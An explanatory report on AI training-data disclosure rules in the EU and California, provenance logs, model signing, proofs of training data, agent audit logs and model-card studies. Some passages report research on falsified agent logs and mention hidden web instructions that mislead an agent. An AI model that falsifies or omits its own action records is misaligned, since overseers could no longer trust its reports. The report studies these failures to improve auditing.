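BookCorpus contains just under a billion words. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of training text, several thousand times as much. A person glancing at one document per second, without breaks, would need almost 32 years to get through a billion documents. Nobody can read a collection that large, so developers have to describe it with statistics and samples.

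Some of the questions also become impossible to answer. A scraped web page rarely comes with its author's age or native language, and, as Gebru and colleagues acknowledged, the collector may have no way of asking for consent. Data licensed from a publisher may come with a contract that limits what either side can disclose. A full account of synthetic data, which is generated by another AI model, would also have to cover that model's training data, and perhaps the data of the model before it. Data from users grows every day, and a detailed description could expose private conversations. For datasets that change constantly, Gebru and colleagues suggested recording the number of items per second instead of the total.

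The practical alternative is a summary by source, which lists where the data came from without describing each item. It can show that a developer used public web archives or its customers' chats, but usually not whether the data includes a particular novel or how much weight each source had. For example, two developers could publish identical summaries listing web pages, computer code and licensed books, even if one model's training data was 90% web pages and the other's was 90% code. Those models would probably behave very differently.

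### The European template and one completed summary

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, which can serve many different tasks, to publish a summary of each model's training content by the time the model enters the EU market. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the fields for this summary. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra is dated 2 September 2026, the day before the model went on the market.

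| Field | What the Commission asks for | What OpenAI answered for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Developer, model, any parent model, date of market entry | OpenAI Ireland; not a fine-tune of an earlier model; 3 September 2026 |
| Size and character | One of three size bands each for text, images, audio and video; latest collection date; languages | The top band for all four; some data as late as August 2026; many languages, with strong English coverage |
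| Public datasets | Name and link for each large dataset, and a general description of the rest | "Text from Common Crawl", and a general description |
| Private datasets | Whether rightsholders licensed any data, yes or no; names of other private datasets if already public | A third box, "Other", for licensing; a general description of data from partners |
| Scraped data | Names and behaviour of crawlers, dates, kinds of site, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content | GPTBot; about March 2013 to May 2026; kinds of site, but no domain names |
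| User data | Whether the developer used conversations with the model, or data from its other services | No to the first; yes to the second, naming ChatGPT and Codex |
| Synthetic data | Names of models on the market that generated it, and a description of any others | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, plus unnamed specialised models |
| Other sources | A description | Examples created by OpenAI, its vendors and experienced professionals |
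| Processing | How the developer respects opt-outs and removes illegal content | Obeys robots.txt; filters that "may include" keyword rules and classifiers |

ChatGPT users can learn from this record that their conversations may have been used to train the model, depending on their privacy settings. The entry on synthetic data names three earlier models, including GPT-5.4, so anyone who finds a bias in GPT-5.4 has a reason to test Astra for it.

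The entries that would be most useful to writers and publishers are the weakest. The Commission asks for domain names and gives "example.com" as a sample answer, but OpenAI lists categories such as patent repositories and region-specific portals. OpenAI also does not say which of Common Crawl's periodic snapshots of the web it used, so nobody can tell which ones to search for a particular page. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that none of the developers assessed had named the sites they crawled and that most had left out the Common Crawl version.

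The entry on public datasets is also odd. The Commission counts a dataset as large if it makes up more than 3% of the developer's public data of any one type, such as images. OpenAI ticked the boxes for images, video and audio, but the only large dataset it names is a text one. If the answer is complete, OpenAI must have used at least 34 public datasets each for images, video and audio, none of them making up more than 3% of its public data of that type. That is possible, but a regulator might reasonably ask about it.

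The crawling period OpenAI reports begins more than two years before the company existed, so part of that material presumably came from someone else's crawl. OpenAI also denies using conversations with "the AI model" but confirms using conversations from ChatGPT. It may have taken "the AI model" to mean only Astra, which had no public users before its release.

Even a perfect answer would leave a lot out, because the Commission chose not to ask for individual works or the exact mix of sources. The middle band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so one model in that band could have been trained on 10,000 times as much text as another. If a developer's public text datasets add up to 10 trillion tokens, it has to name only those above 300 billion. BookCorpus is less than 1% of that threshold, so the developer could train a model on all of it today without having to name it.

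The rule on domain names has a similar effect. If a crawler copied text from 2 million domains, a list that followed the rule would contain 200,000 of them and would probably leave out a poet's small website. The Commission recommends that developers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a particular domain, but this is voluntary. The AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, can check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly and can fine the developer, but it does not check individual works. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August 2026.

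### California's twelve topics

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) notes that the summary must address twelve topics. The developer must give the sources or owners of the datasets, how the data serve the system's purpose, and the number (or a range) and types of data points. It must also disclose whether the data include anything under copyright, trademark or patent, whether it bought or licensed the data, and whether they contain personal information or aggregate consumer information. The remaining topics are any cleaning or processing, the period of collection, the dates the developer first used the datasets, and any use of synthetic data.

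Most of this overlaps with the European template, but California asks directly whether the training data includes copyrighted material. Most recent writing on the web is under copyright automatically, so nearly every developer that trains on web pages should answer yes, and a writer learns little from the answer. The European list of domains would be more useful if companies supplied it. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether the chatbot Grok was trained on their drawings. California's summary may give the illustrator a source and a collection period to investigate, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

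### Secrecy, liability and feasibility

Grok's developer, xAI, sued to block AB 2013 in December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its complaint about a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The company argues that datasets are valuable because they are not public, so competitors would gain from the disclosure. Its two main constitutional claims are that the state is forcing it to give up trade secrets in violation of the Fifth Amendment, and that a compulsory summary is forced speech in violation of the First (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*).

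In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that the judge criticised the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. The judge found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, but did not make a final ruling on whether the law is constitutional. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and, according to Popular AI, had not published a decision by 28 November.

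The secrecy objection has some force, because naming an obscure archive that makes a model much better at chemistry would help the developer's rivals. But the objection is weaker against a summary than against full disclosure. Much of a developer's skill lies in how it filters and mixes its data, which is why the Commission left the exact mix out of its template. The Commission also asks for less detail about licensed data than about public datasets, which competitors can download anyway. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), which discusses the institute's brief in the appeal, argues that large companies control what the public can learn about these systems and that disclosure would let people make informed choices. The argument depends on the summaries being specific enough to inform people, and Astra's often isn't.

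Copyright liability is a separate objection. Gebru and colleagues warned in their original proposal that a datasheet might expose its creators to legal risk, and the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* says the European summaries may do the same to developers. One reply is that any liability comes from copying the work, not from admitting it, and that a stated aim of the summaries is to help rightsholders enforce their rights. That is a good answer in principle, but a developer that names a disputed source is still easier to sue than one that writes "publicly available data". Developers therefore have an incentive to be vague if the law accepts vague answers.

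The third objection is that detailed disclosure is impossible. AB 412, another Californian bill, would require developers to identify the copyrighted works they used. Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) objects that the necessary information often does not exist. BookCorpus is an example, since nobody could establish afterwards even how many authors it had. The web also has no complete register of who owns what. But developers can know the domain names they used, because a crawler needs a page's address to fetch it. Small developers have also completed the European template. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) considered the summary for Apertus, a family of Swiss models trained partly on public datasets, good enough for others to copy.

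Rightsholders who want more detail can go to court, where a judge can press the developer for it. In a copyright case against Meta, the company disclosed only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training material. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that the judge found that number hard to believe. But the rightsholder normally bears the burden of proof, and first needs some reason to think the developer used the work. A summary without domain names or dataset versions rarely provides one.

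## How provenance logs work and what they prove

Some of BookCorpus's history was already lost for good when Bandy and Vincent documented it. Developers can avoid this by keeping a provenance log, in which software records each event as it happens and makes later tampering easy to detect. The cryptography is strong, but it guarantees less than people often assume.

### Three records called provenance

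Before release, a developer can record a model's lineage, the chain of earlier models and datasets it came from. A runtime log records what a system does in use, such as which tools the model called and who approved an action. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, 2026) proposes a single record that covers both and adds the approvals and waivers behind each change, so that an organisation can reconstruct who authorised what.

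Provenance can also mean the origin of a single output. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, maintains a standard for content credentials, which are signed metadata attached to an image, video or other file. They can show that a picture came from an AI tool and that someone later cropped it. They don't describe the tool's training data, and a screenshot of the picture doesn't retain them.

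### How a chained log works

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a hash of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

In a chained log, the software calculates each entry's hash from the entry's content and the previous entry's hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an authorisation system for AI agents in which each row's hash is the SHA-256 of the previous row's hash, a sequence number and the row's content. If someone changes an old entry, every later hash changes too.

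Suppose a bank fine-tunes a model and its software logs four events. To keep the arithmetic simple, the log uses a toy hash that starts at 0. For each new entry, the software multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the number in the entry, and keeps the last three digits.

| Entry | Event | Calculation | Original hash | Hash if 250 becomes 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loaded 412 policy documents | 7 × 0 + 412 = 412 | 412 | 412 |
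| 2 | Added 250 customer chats | 7 × 412 + 250 = 3,134 | 134 | 909 |
| 3 | Trained for 600 steps | 7 × 134 + 600 = 1,538 | 538 | 963 |
| 4 | Passed 38 safety tests | 7 × 538 + 38 = 3,804 | 804 | 779 |

The bank later receives a privacy complaint, and an employee changes 250 to 25. If the employee changes nothing else, an examiner who recalculates the hash of entry 2 gets 909 instead of the stored 134. Replacing 134 with 909 only moves the mismatch to entry 3, because the software calculated 538 from 134. To remove every mismatch, the employee has to recalculate the hashes of entries 2, 3 and 4, which changes the log's final hash to 779.

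A digital signature makes this harder. The logging software signs each hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An employee without the secret key can rewrite the hashes but can't sign them. But the bank has the key, so its managers could rewrite and re-sign the whole log. To guard against that, the bank has to give the latest hash to an outsider when it is created. An auditor who wrote down 804 can tell that a log ending in 779 is a different log.

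A timestamping service or a public log can do the same job as the auditor. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) cites as an example Certificate Transparency, a public log of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. It also notes that an append-only log under the operator's own control still requires outsiders to trust the operator. An outside copy protects only the entries made before it, so a bank that sends out a hash every midnight can still rewrite this morning's entries.

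The toy hash is too weak for real use. Entry 2 would have had the same hash if the bank had added 1,250 chats, because only the last three digits count. A forger could hide the change from 250 to 25 by changing the 600 training steps to 175, which brings the hash of entry 3 back to 538. SHA-256 has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, and nobody knows a practical way to alter an entry so that it produces a chosen hash.

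### What an intact chain proves

If the chain is intact and its last hash matches the outsider's copy, the entries are the ones the software wrote, in the order it wrote them, but they may still be false. If the bank had logged 25 chats from the start, the auditor would have received the hash 779, and every later check would have succeeded. If the software had skipped the chats, the hashes would have been 412, 484, 426, and that log would also have passed.

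Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tried this with a real AI agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps using tools such as email or a code editor. The program that runs an agent, called a harness, usually also writes the agent's log. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to aider, a programming harness, then made it leave the model's reply out of the log in 14 runs and insert a sentence the model had never produced in another 14. The chain verified in all 28 runs.

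Logs can also lose events without sabotage. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, the log had this gap or a similar one, yet every log looked complete.

Careful reading does not reliably reveal whether a log has been altered. Dai and colleagues made one change in each of 115 logs and asked people and AI models to judge whether logs had been altered. By majority vote of three readers per log, people flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the untouched ones. One AI model flagged 85% of the altered logs but also 42% of the untouched ones.

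Dai and colleagues recorded everything that passed between the harness and the model in a separate ledger, kept outside the harness. They then compared the ledger with the harness's own log to find entries that had been left out of the log or made up. With all the rules fixed in advance, this method caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. However, none of the 16 agent frameworks that the team audited kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework itself.

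Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves a rule, under simple assumptions, for what evidence an auditor needs. To refute the claim that a person approved every email, the auditor needs only one email with no matching entry in a complete log of approvals. To confirm the claim, the auditor needs a record that the operator does not write and that would have shown any exception. Accountants similarly check a company's books against its bank statements, which the company does not write. A second log kept by the same team adds little, since a team willing to falsify one log could falsify both.

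### Signed models, build attestations and bills of materials

Model signing applies the same cryptography to the files a developer releases. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the signing tool hashes every file in the model and lists the hashes in a manifest. The developer signs the manifest, and a deployer who downloads the model recalculates the hashes and checks the signature. Google (2025) announced the first stable version of a signing library with the chipmaker NVIDIA and the security firm HiddenLayer, and wrote that users can verify that the model they have is exactly the one its developers created.

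A signature on a model's files lets users detect whether they have been corrupted or swapped, but not whether the model is biased. A quantised copy has different files, so whoever makes it has to sign it separately. People who use a model through an API never receive the files, so they need other tests to tell whether the provider is running the published weights.

Deployers also need to know whose signature to expect, because a valid signature from an unfamiliar email address proves very little. The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* takes as input the signer's claimed identity and the login service that confirms it.

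Adoption has started with a few large companies. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and the OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, says it has also built signing into Google's model-sharing site Kaggle. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) still labelled the Python tool alpha, an early stage of development. Signing is usable, but few deployers can yet insist on it without ruling out many of the models they might want.

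A build attestation is a signed statement from the system that produced a file, describing how it produced it. The best-known framework is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which comes from ordinary software. Its first level requires a record of the build. The second requires a hosted build service to generate and sign the record, and the third also requires the service to prevent the people running the build from forging it. For a model, the attestation could name the training program, the base model and the hashes of the datasets.

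A provenance log is better evidence of lineage than a note from the training team, provided the team does not control the build service that generates it. However, large developers often run their own training systems, and a sceptic can't repeat a months-long training run as easily as a ten-minute software build. Adoption for training also seems low. According to *AIBoMGen* (2026), most mainstream AI training platforms put usability and flexibility ahead of verifiability.

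An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable inventory of the parts of an AI system. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) traces the idea to manufacturers' parts lists. The inventory is most useful when a part turns out to be bad. If researchers find illegal images in a public dataset, for example, a company with good inventories can quickly look up which of its models used the dataset.

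The two main formats originally covered ordinary software and later added fields for AI. SPDX 3.0, from the Linux Foundation, can record a model's type, training settings, energy use and known limitations, as well as a dataset's collection method and biases. It can also link a model to its training data. CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, lists a model as a component and can attach a model card with its task, architecture, datasets and test results. CycloneDX 1.6 became an international standard, ECMA-424, in June 2024, according to *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026).

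*AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) compared both formats with a list of security checks and found considerable overlap in SPDX 3.0 but little in CycloneDX 1.6. Neither had dedicated fields for whether a model file is safe to load, although some file formats can run hidden code when opened. Nor did they have dedicated fields for adapters, quantisation or tests of the running model. Two model files that behave very differently could therefore have almost the same inventory.

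*AIBoMGen* reports that adoption of AI bills of materials is still limited because few people know about them, the tools are immature and upkeep is manual. In a survey it cites, only about half of respondents were familiar with bills of materials even for ordinary software. It recommends building AI bills of materials into existing development tools. This is compatible with Gebru and colleagues' opposition to automating datasheets, because software can list every file in a dataset but a person has to explain why someone collected it.

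### Proofs of training data

A developer can leave a dataset out of an inventory and still sign it. To rule this out, an outsider would need proof that particular data, and nothing else, produced the released weights. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the term "Proof-of-Training-Data" for procedures that provide this kind of proof.

One approach is to repeat part of the training. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes an earlier method called proof-of-learning, in which the developer hands over checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) and a list of the data used between them. The verifier trains from one checkpoint to the next and rejects the proof if the result differs too much from the developer's. Checking every interval would mean repeating the whole training run, so the verifier has to rely on spot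 checks. If the verifier replays each step with probability p and the developer cheated on k steps, the chance of replaying at least one dishonest step is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p is 1%, spot checks have a 1% chance of catching a single dishonest step, a 63% chance of catching at least one of 100, and a more than 99% chance of catching at least one of 500. They will therefore probably detect a large undeclared dataset but miss a single undeclared batch.

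The verifier also needs to know where training began. Otherwise a developer could secretly train on pirated books, present the resulting weights as a fresh start, and give an accurate proof of everything afterwards. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues have the developer commit in advance to the random seed, the number from which software generates the starting weights. They also use the fact that models temporarily do unusually well on examples they were just trained on. If a developer claims to have used certain data just before a checkpoint, the model at that checkpoint should do unusually well on that data. Their procedures caught every attack known from research on proof-of-learning.

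Showing that a model saw the declared data does not show that it saw nothing else. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) compared methods and found that this kind of statistical check could not reliably detect added data. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that Choi and colleagues' procedure also fails when the data is not fully known before training. This is the case in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts at a task.

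In Liu and Sharma's method, software records fingerprints of the data and of the weights before and after every training step and adds them to a signed, chained log. It also replays a random 1% of the steps as a spot check. For a model with 2 billion parameters (individual weights), the method made training take up to 19% longer and use up to 11% more memory. Someone who has the weights but not the training data can use the log to check whether a test's questions were in that data.

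The largest model in these experiments was small by current standards. The fast version of the method also assumes that the developer can't tamper with the scrambled program that signs the log. That is a strong assumption, because the program runs on the developer's own machines and the developer has a motive to cheat. Because the log contains fingerprints of exact text, the check would miss a paraphrase of a test question, or text written by another model that had seen the question.

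Zero-knowledge proofs let a developer prove that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the private inputs, and without anyone having to trust a program on the developer's machine. The developer first publishes a commitment to the data and weights, a short fingerprint that stops it from swapping them later, and then proves that training on that data produced those weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a system in which the verifier learns whether the training followed a declared policy but never sees the training examples. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes another system, ZkAudit, in which auditors can later request further calculations on the committed material.

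The obstacle is the time it takes to compute the proofs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one fine-tuning step takes two to four minutes on a data-centre chip for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving a 10,000-step fine-tuning run that took roughly half an hour would take two to four weeks. These figures are for a less demanding kind of fine-tuning that trains only a small adapter, so proving the full training of a leading model is far from feasible for now.

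Some proofs require much less computation because they establish much less. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) offers a zero-knowledge proof of training that requires no more computation as the number of training steps grows. Xia and colleagues report a time of 131 seconds for one short audit of a 13-billion-parameter model. The developer proves only that the committed weights reach a claimed score on text the auditor chose. This is useful evidence about performance, but a novelist could not use it to find out whether the developer used a particular book.

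Secure hardware is faster, but outsiders have to trust the chipmaker. Even a perfect proof would only connect the weights to a file. It could show that the bank's model learned from a certain collection of chats, but not that the customers had agreed to that use.

### Logs for AI agents

It is easier to find a second writer for a runtime log, because an agent's actions usually pass through other systems. Zhao works through an invented case in which a firm's agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm's policy is that a person must first approve a grant, a recorded permission that names the recipient and the attachment. A good log entry for such an email would contain these fields:

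| Field | Example | What an investigator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Time and reference number | 4 March 2026, 10:02:14; tx-19 | Match the entry with other systems' logs |
| Agent version | doc-agent 2.4.1 | Find out which model, tools and controls were in force |
| Person | The account the agent was acting for | Find out whom to ask |
| Action and its details | Send email; the recipient; a hash of the attachment | Establish what the agent did |
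| Permission | Grant g-5531 and the server that issued it | Check that the approval covered this email |

For one email, the authorisation server logged a person's approval at 10:02:11 and the mail gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15. Both entries listed the same recipient and attachment. Another email went to a press address after someone clicked to confirm it in the agent's chat window, but it broke the policy because the server had no grant for it. The gateway recorded four emails from the agent's account, while the agent's signed and chained log had only three.

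Zhao found that a draft internet standard for agent identity would require logs to record the requested action but not details such as the recipient. This omission is serious because sending a contract to the client and sending it to a journalist would look the same in the log. But even the most detailed entry can't show whether the person who clicked "approve" understood what the agent was about to do.

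Full logs soon become large. Suppose a company's agents carry out a million tasks a day, with 50 steps per task and 20 kilobytes of text per step. The logs would grow by a terabyte a day, or about 180 terabytes in six months. Entries of 500 bytes, enough for the fields in the table, would take up less than 5 terabytes over the same six months. But the shorter log would show only that the agent opened a web page, not what was on it, so an investigator might never find the hidden instructions that misled it.

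Privacy is probably the tighter limit, since the full text may contain medical questions, passwords or other people's letters. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) encrypts the contents of each entry by default and lets the operator disclose events one at a time. Its target is to add less than a millisecond per event, and it explicitly does not guarantee that every event reaches the log.

Software can delete personal data from a log without breaking the log's hash chain. The system in *aiAuthZ* erases the encrypted contents of old entries but keeps the rows. The chain still verifies because each row's hash covers a hash of the contents, not the contents themselves. The remaining hash protects long documents well, but someone could recover a phone number by hashing every possible number and looking for a match, unless the system mixes in a secret random value before hashing.

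### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act's logging rules cover high-risk systems, such as many of those used in hiring or credit scoring, and will apply from December 2027 at the earliest. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these systems must be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after it goes on the market, and oversee its everyday operation.

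Article 12 specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a police database. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The system need not log the faces of passers-by who matched nobody, which protects their privacy. But without those records, the required log can't be used to work out how often the system missed someone it should have recognised.

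Article 19 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers (roughly, the system's developers) to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers. Data protection law may require either of them to delete personal data sooner. Six months is short for a system that rejects loan applicants, who may not suspect discrimination until much later. A sensible operator would keep a brief log for as long as people can challenge a decision, and delete the full text earlier.

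The Act leaves most of the detail to technical standards. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) summarises a draft international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, under which systems would log routine operation, automated checks and human interventions, including error messages and attempts to recover. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) explains that a European standard will connect this work to the Act's requirements. Neither standard was final in September 2026, according to Zhao, who also criticises Article 12 for not specifying which records would settle a given claim or who should write them.

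*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from confusion between people and the system about who is responsible for what, which a log of inputs, outputs and errors won't show. It proposes recording more of the interaction. That would help explain why a reviewer accepted a bad recommendation, but it would also give employers a detailed record of how their staff work, which is a good reason to restrict who can read it.

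## How much developers disclose in practice

In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 open-weight models with the most downloads on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 498 (99.6%) had a model card, 85.0% had an explicit licence and 75.2% had safety-specific fields, but only 21.2% had an acceptable-use policy, which lists the uses the developer forbids.

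Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models on its website, but Chae and colleagues didn't count it because neither the model cards nor the licences mention it. Qwen models make up 19.2% of the sample, and including them would almost double the share of models with a policy, to about 40%. The lower figure is more useful to deployers, because they can't follow a policy they don't know about.

### Counting keywords

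The 75.2% figure for safety needs more caution. Chae and colleagues identified safety content by searching the cards for keywords in twelve risk categories from a framework by NIST, the US standards agency, and some of these keywords are ordinary words. "Capabilities" counts towards both information security and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, "environment" towards environmental impact, and "synthetic" towards obscene or abusive content.

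A model card containing the sentence "The model has strong coding capabilities and learned from synthetic data in a simulated environment" would score in four risk categories without mentioning any danger. The two most common categories in the sample were information security, with 288 models, and chemical to nuclear risks, with 256. Both include the word "capabilities", which almost any developer would use to advertise a model.

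In an earlier study, *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2024) searched popular Hugging Face model cards for words connected with ethics, then read a random sample of 243 hits. In 88 of these (36%), the card contained nothing relevant. "Bias" was sometimes a statistical term, and "private" often described a dataset that the developer had not released. If Chae and colleagues' search had the same error rate, the share of models with real safety content would fall from 75% to about 48%. This is only an illustration, because the two studies searched for different words.

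A model card may include a section on ethics or safety that tells deployers little. Gao and colleagues found identical passages on ethics in many cards, and Chae and colleagues found safety sections that warned of harmful content without describing any test. A deployer can't act on a warning that a model "may generate harmful content", because it applies to every language model.

Grading what model cards say shows more about disclosure than counting their words. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) graded whether 100 Hugging Face model cards covered each topic in detail, only mentioned it or left it out. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, test scores and computing requirements. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation and about 60% mentioned bias, but often superficially.

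### Popularity and the older record

Chae and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between a model's downloads and the number of governance-related keywords in its card, even though more people depend on widely used models. They report that a curve fitted to downloads accounted for less than 1% of the variation in keyword counts (R² below 0.01).

The developer mattered more. Cards from Meta and Google had many safety keywords, while cards for Qwen models had few. Cards from the same company also tended to resemble each other. This suggests that a company's habits shape its cards more than user demand does.

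The result has two weaknesses. Keyword counts are a noisy measure of depth, and noise lowers R² even when a real relationship exists. All 500 models are also popular, so the comparison is between the very popular and the extremely popular. Popularity made a clear difference in the much wider sample of Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*. In October 2022 they found 74,970 models on Hugging Face, of which 32,111 had a card. Those models accounted for 90.5% of all downloads. The cards of the 100 most downloaded models were also fuller than the rest:

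| Section | Filled in, all 32,111 cards | Filled in, top 100 cards |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

A filled-in section could still contain little information. Liang and colleagues' topic analysis found that only 26.9% of evaluation sections presented performance results. Since 15.4% of cards had a filled-in evaluation section, only about 4% of all cards had one with results. Fill-in rates for training and environmental impact were rising over time, while those for limitations and evaluation were falling, probably because newcomers were uploading models faster than people were testing them.

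Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues took another count in June 2024 for *Responsible AI in the OSS*. Of 456,545 models that were ready to use, 15.9% had a documented evaluation and 2.2% had documented risks. In a smaller set of 7,902 open-source projects, developers who documented their evaluations were more likely to document risks. But among 789 models on Hugging Face's main public leaderboard for language models, those with higher scores were less likely to have a section on risks. The leaderboard ranked models by accuracy, so disclosing a weakness did not improve a model's rank.

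Model cards almost never report errors for combined groups, a breakdown that Mitchell and colleagues considered very important in 2018. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) selected 48 long cards from the 1,000 most popular models on Hugging Face. Of these, 44 gave no results for combinations of groups. These were some of the best cards on the site, so readers of nearly all of them would miss the DeGraffenreid problem.

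### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The studies of Hugging Face don't cover companies that keep their weights private. The best-known measure of those companies is an annual index from researchers at Stanford and other universities. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), uses 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern what went into a model (such as data and computing power), 30 the model and its tests, and 36 its use after release. A company earns one point for each adequate disclosure.

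Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies. Seven wrote reports on themselves, and the team compiled public information about six more. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed on 89.4% of them. The companies then had a chance to correct errors or publish more information, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average.

The 13 companies averaged 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest score in any edition, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid a very low score but see no benefit in a very high one.

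Companies disclosed the least about their training data. They earned only 15% of the points for describing its properties, such as its size and mix of languages, and eight of the 13 earned none. The companies also disclosed little about computing power, how people use their models and the effects of that use. They did much better on acceptable-use policies and terms of use, which help protect a company in a dispute.

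Twelve of the 13 companies published results from tests of what their models can do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published those results at release. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so outsiders have no good way to tell whether a high score reflects memorized answers more than skill.

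IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing what went into its model, so a company can disclose all this, though the leading laboratories might not be able to do so with as little risk. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, and it sells mainly to other businesses, which may value the documentation. A company that has spent far more on a model and is defending copyright cases has more to lose by describing its data. Developers that publish their models' weights aren't necessarily open about the rest. Among these developers, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30.

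### Whether transparency fell

The average appears to have fallen by 17 points in a year, from 58 in the 2024 edition, but Stanford University (2025) noted when reporting the drop that the criteria had changed. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, while 55 were new and 36 were revised. Many indicators also became stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point with a vague description of its model's capabilities, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

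The set of companies scored also changed. The four newcomers, DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI and Midjourney, averaged 21.5. The other nine averaged about 49, so the newcomers account for nearly half of the apparent fall.

Falling participation also makes the scores harder to interpret. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. Information that companies first published in these reports accounted for much of the improvement in 2024. Mistral submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025, and its score fell by 37 points. The missing report must explain some of that drop, though declining to write one is also a choice about transparency.

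Still, some companies clearly disclosed less. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024, but none of them in 2025. Meta's score halved, although it submitted a report both times. The safest conclusion is that disclosure was poor in 2025 and had worsened at several companies, but nobody can say by how many points the industry as a whole declined.

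This appears to be the latest edition. Wan and colleagues published the paper in a journal in 2026, so citations with that year refer to the same scores. The scores are for models from the first half of 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 3, which the laboratories have since replaced several times.

### Agents

Documentation is thinner for AI agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 widely used agents, with 45 fields of information for each. Only four have their own system card, according to the AI Agent Index website. The developers of 25 agents disclose no internal safety test results, and the researchers found no outside testing for 23. Nine agents have published capability scores, often without matching safety information.

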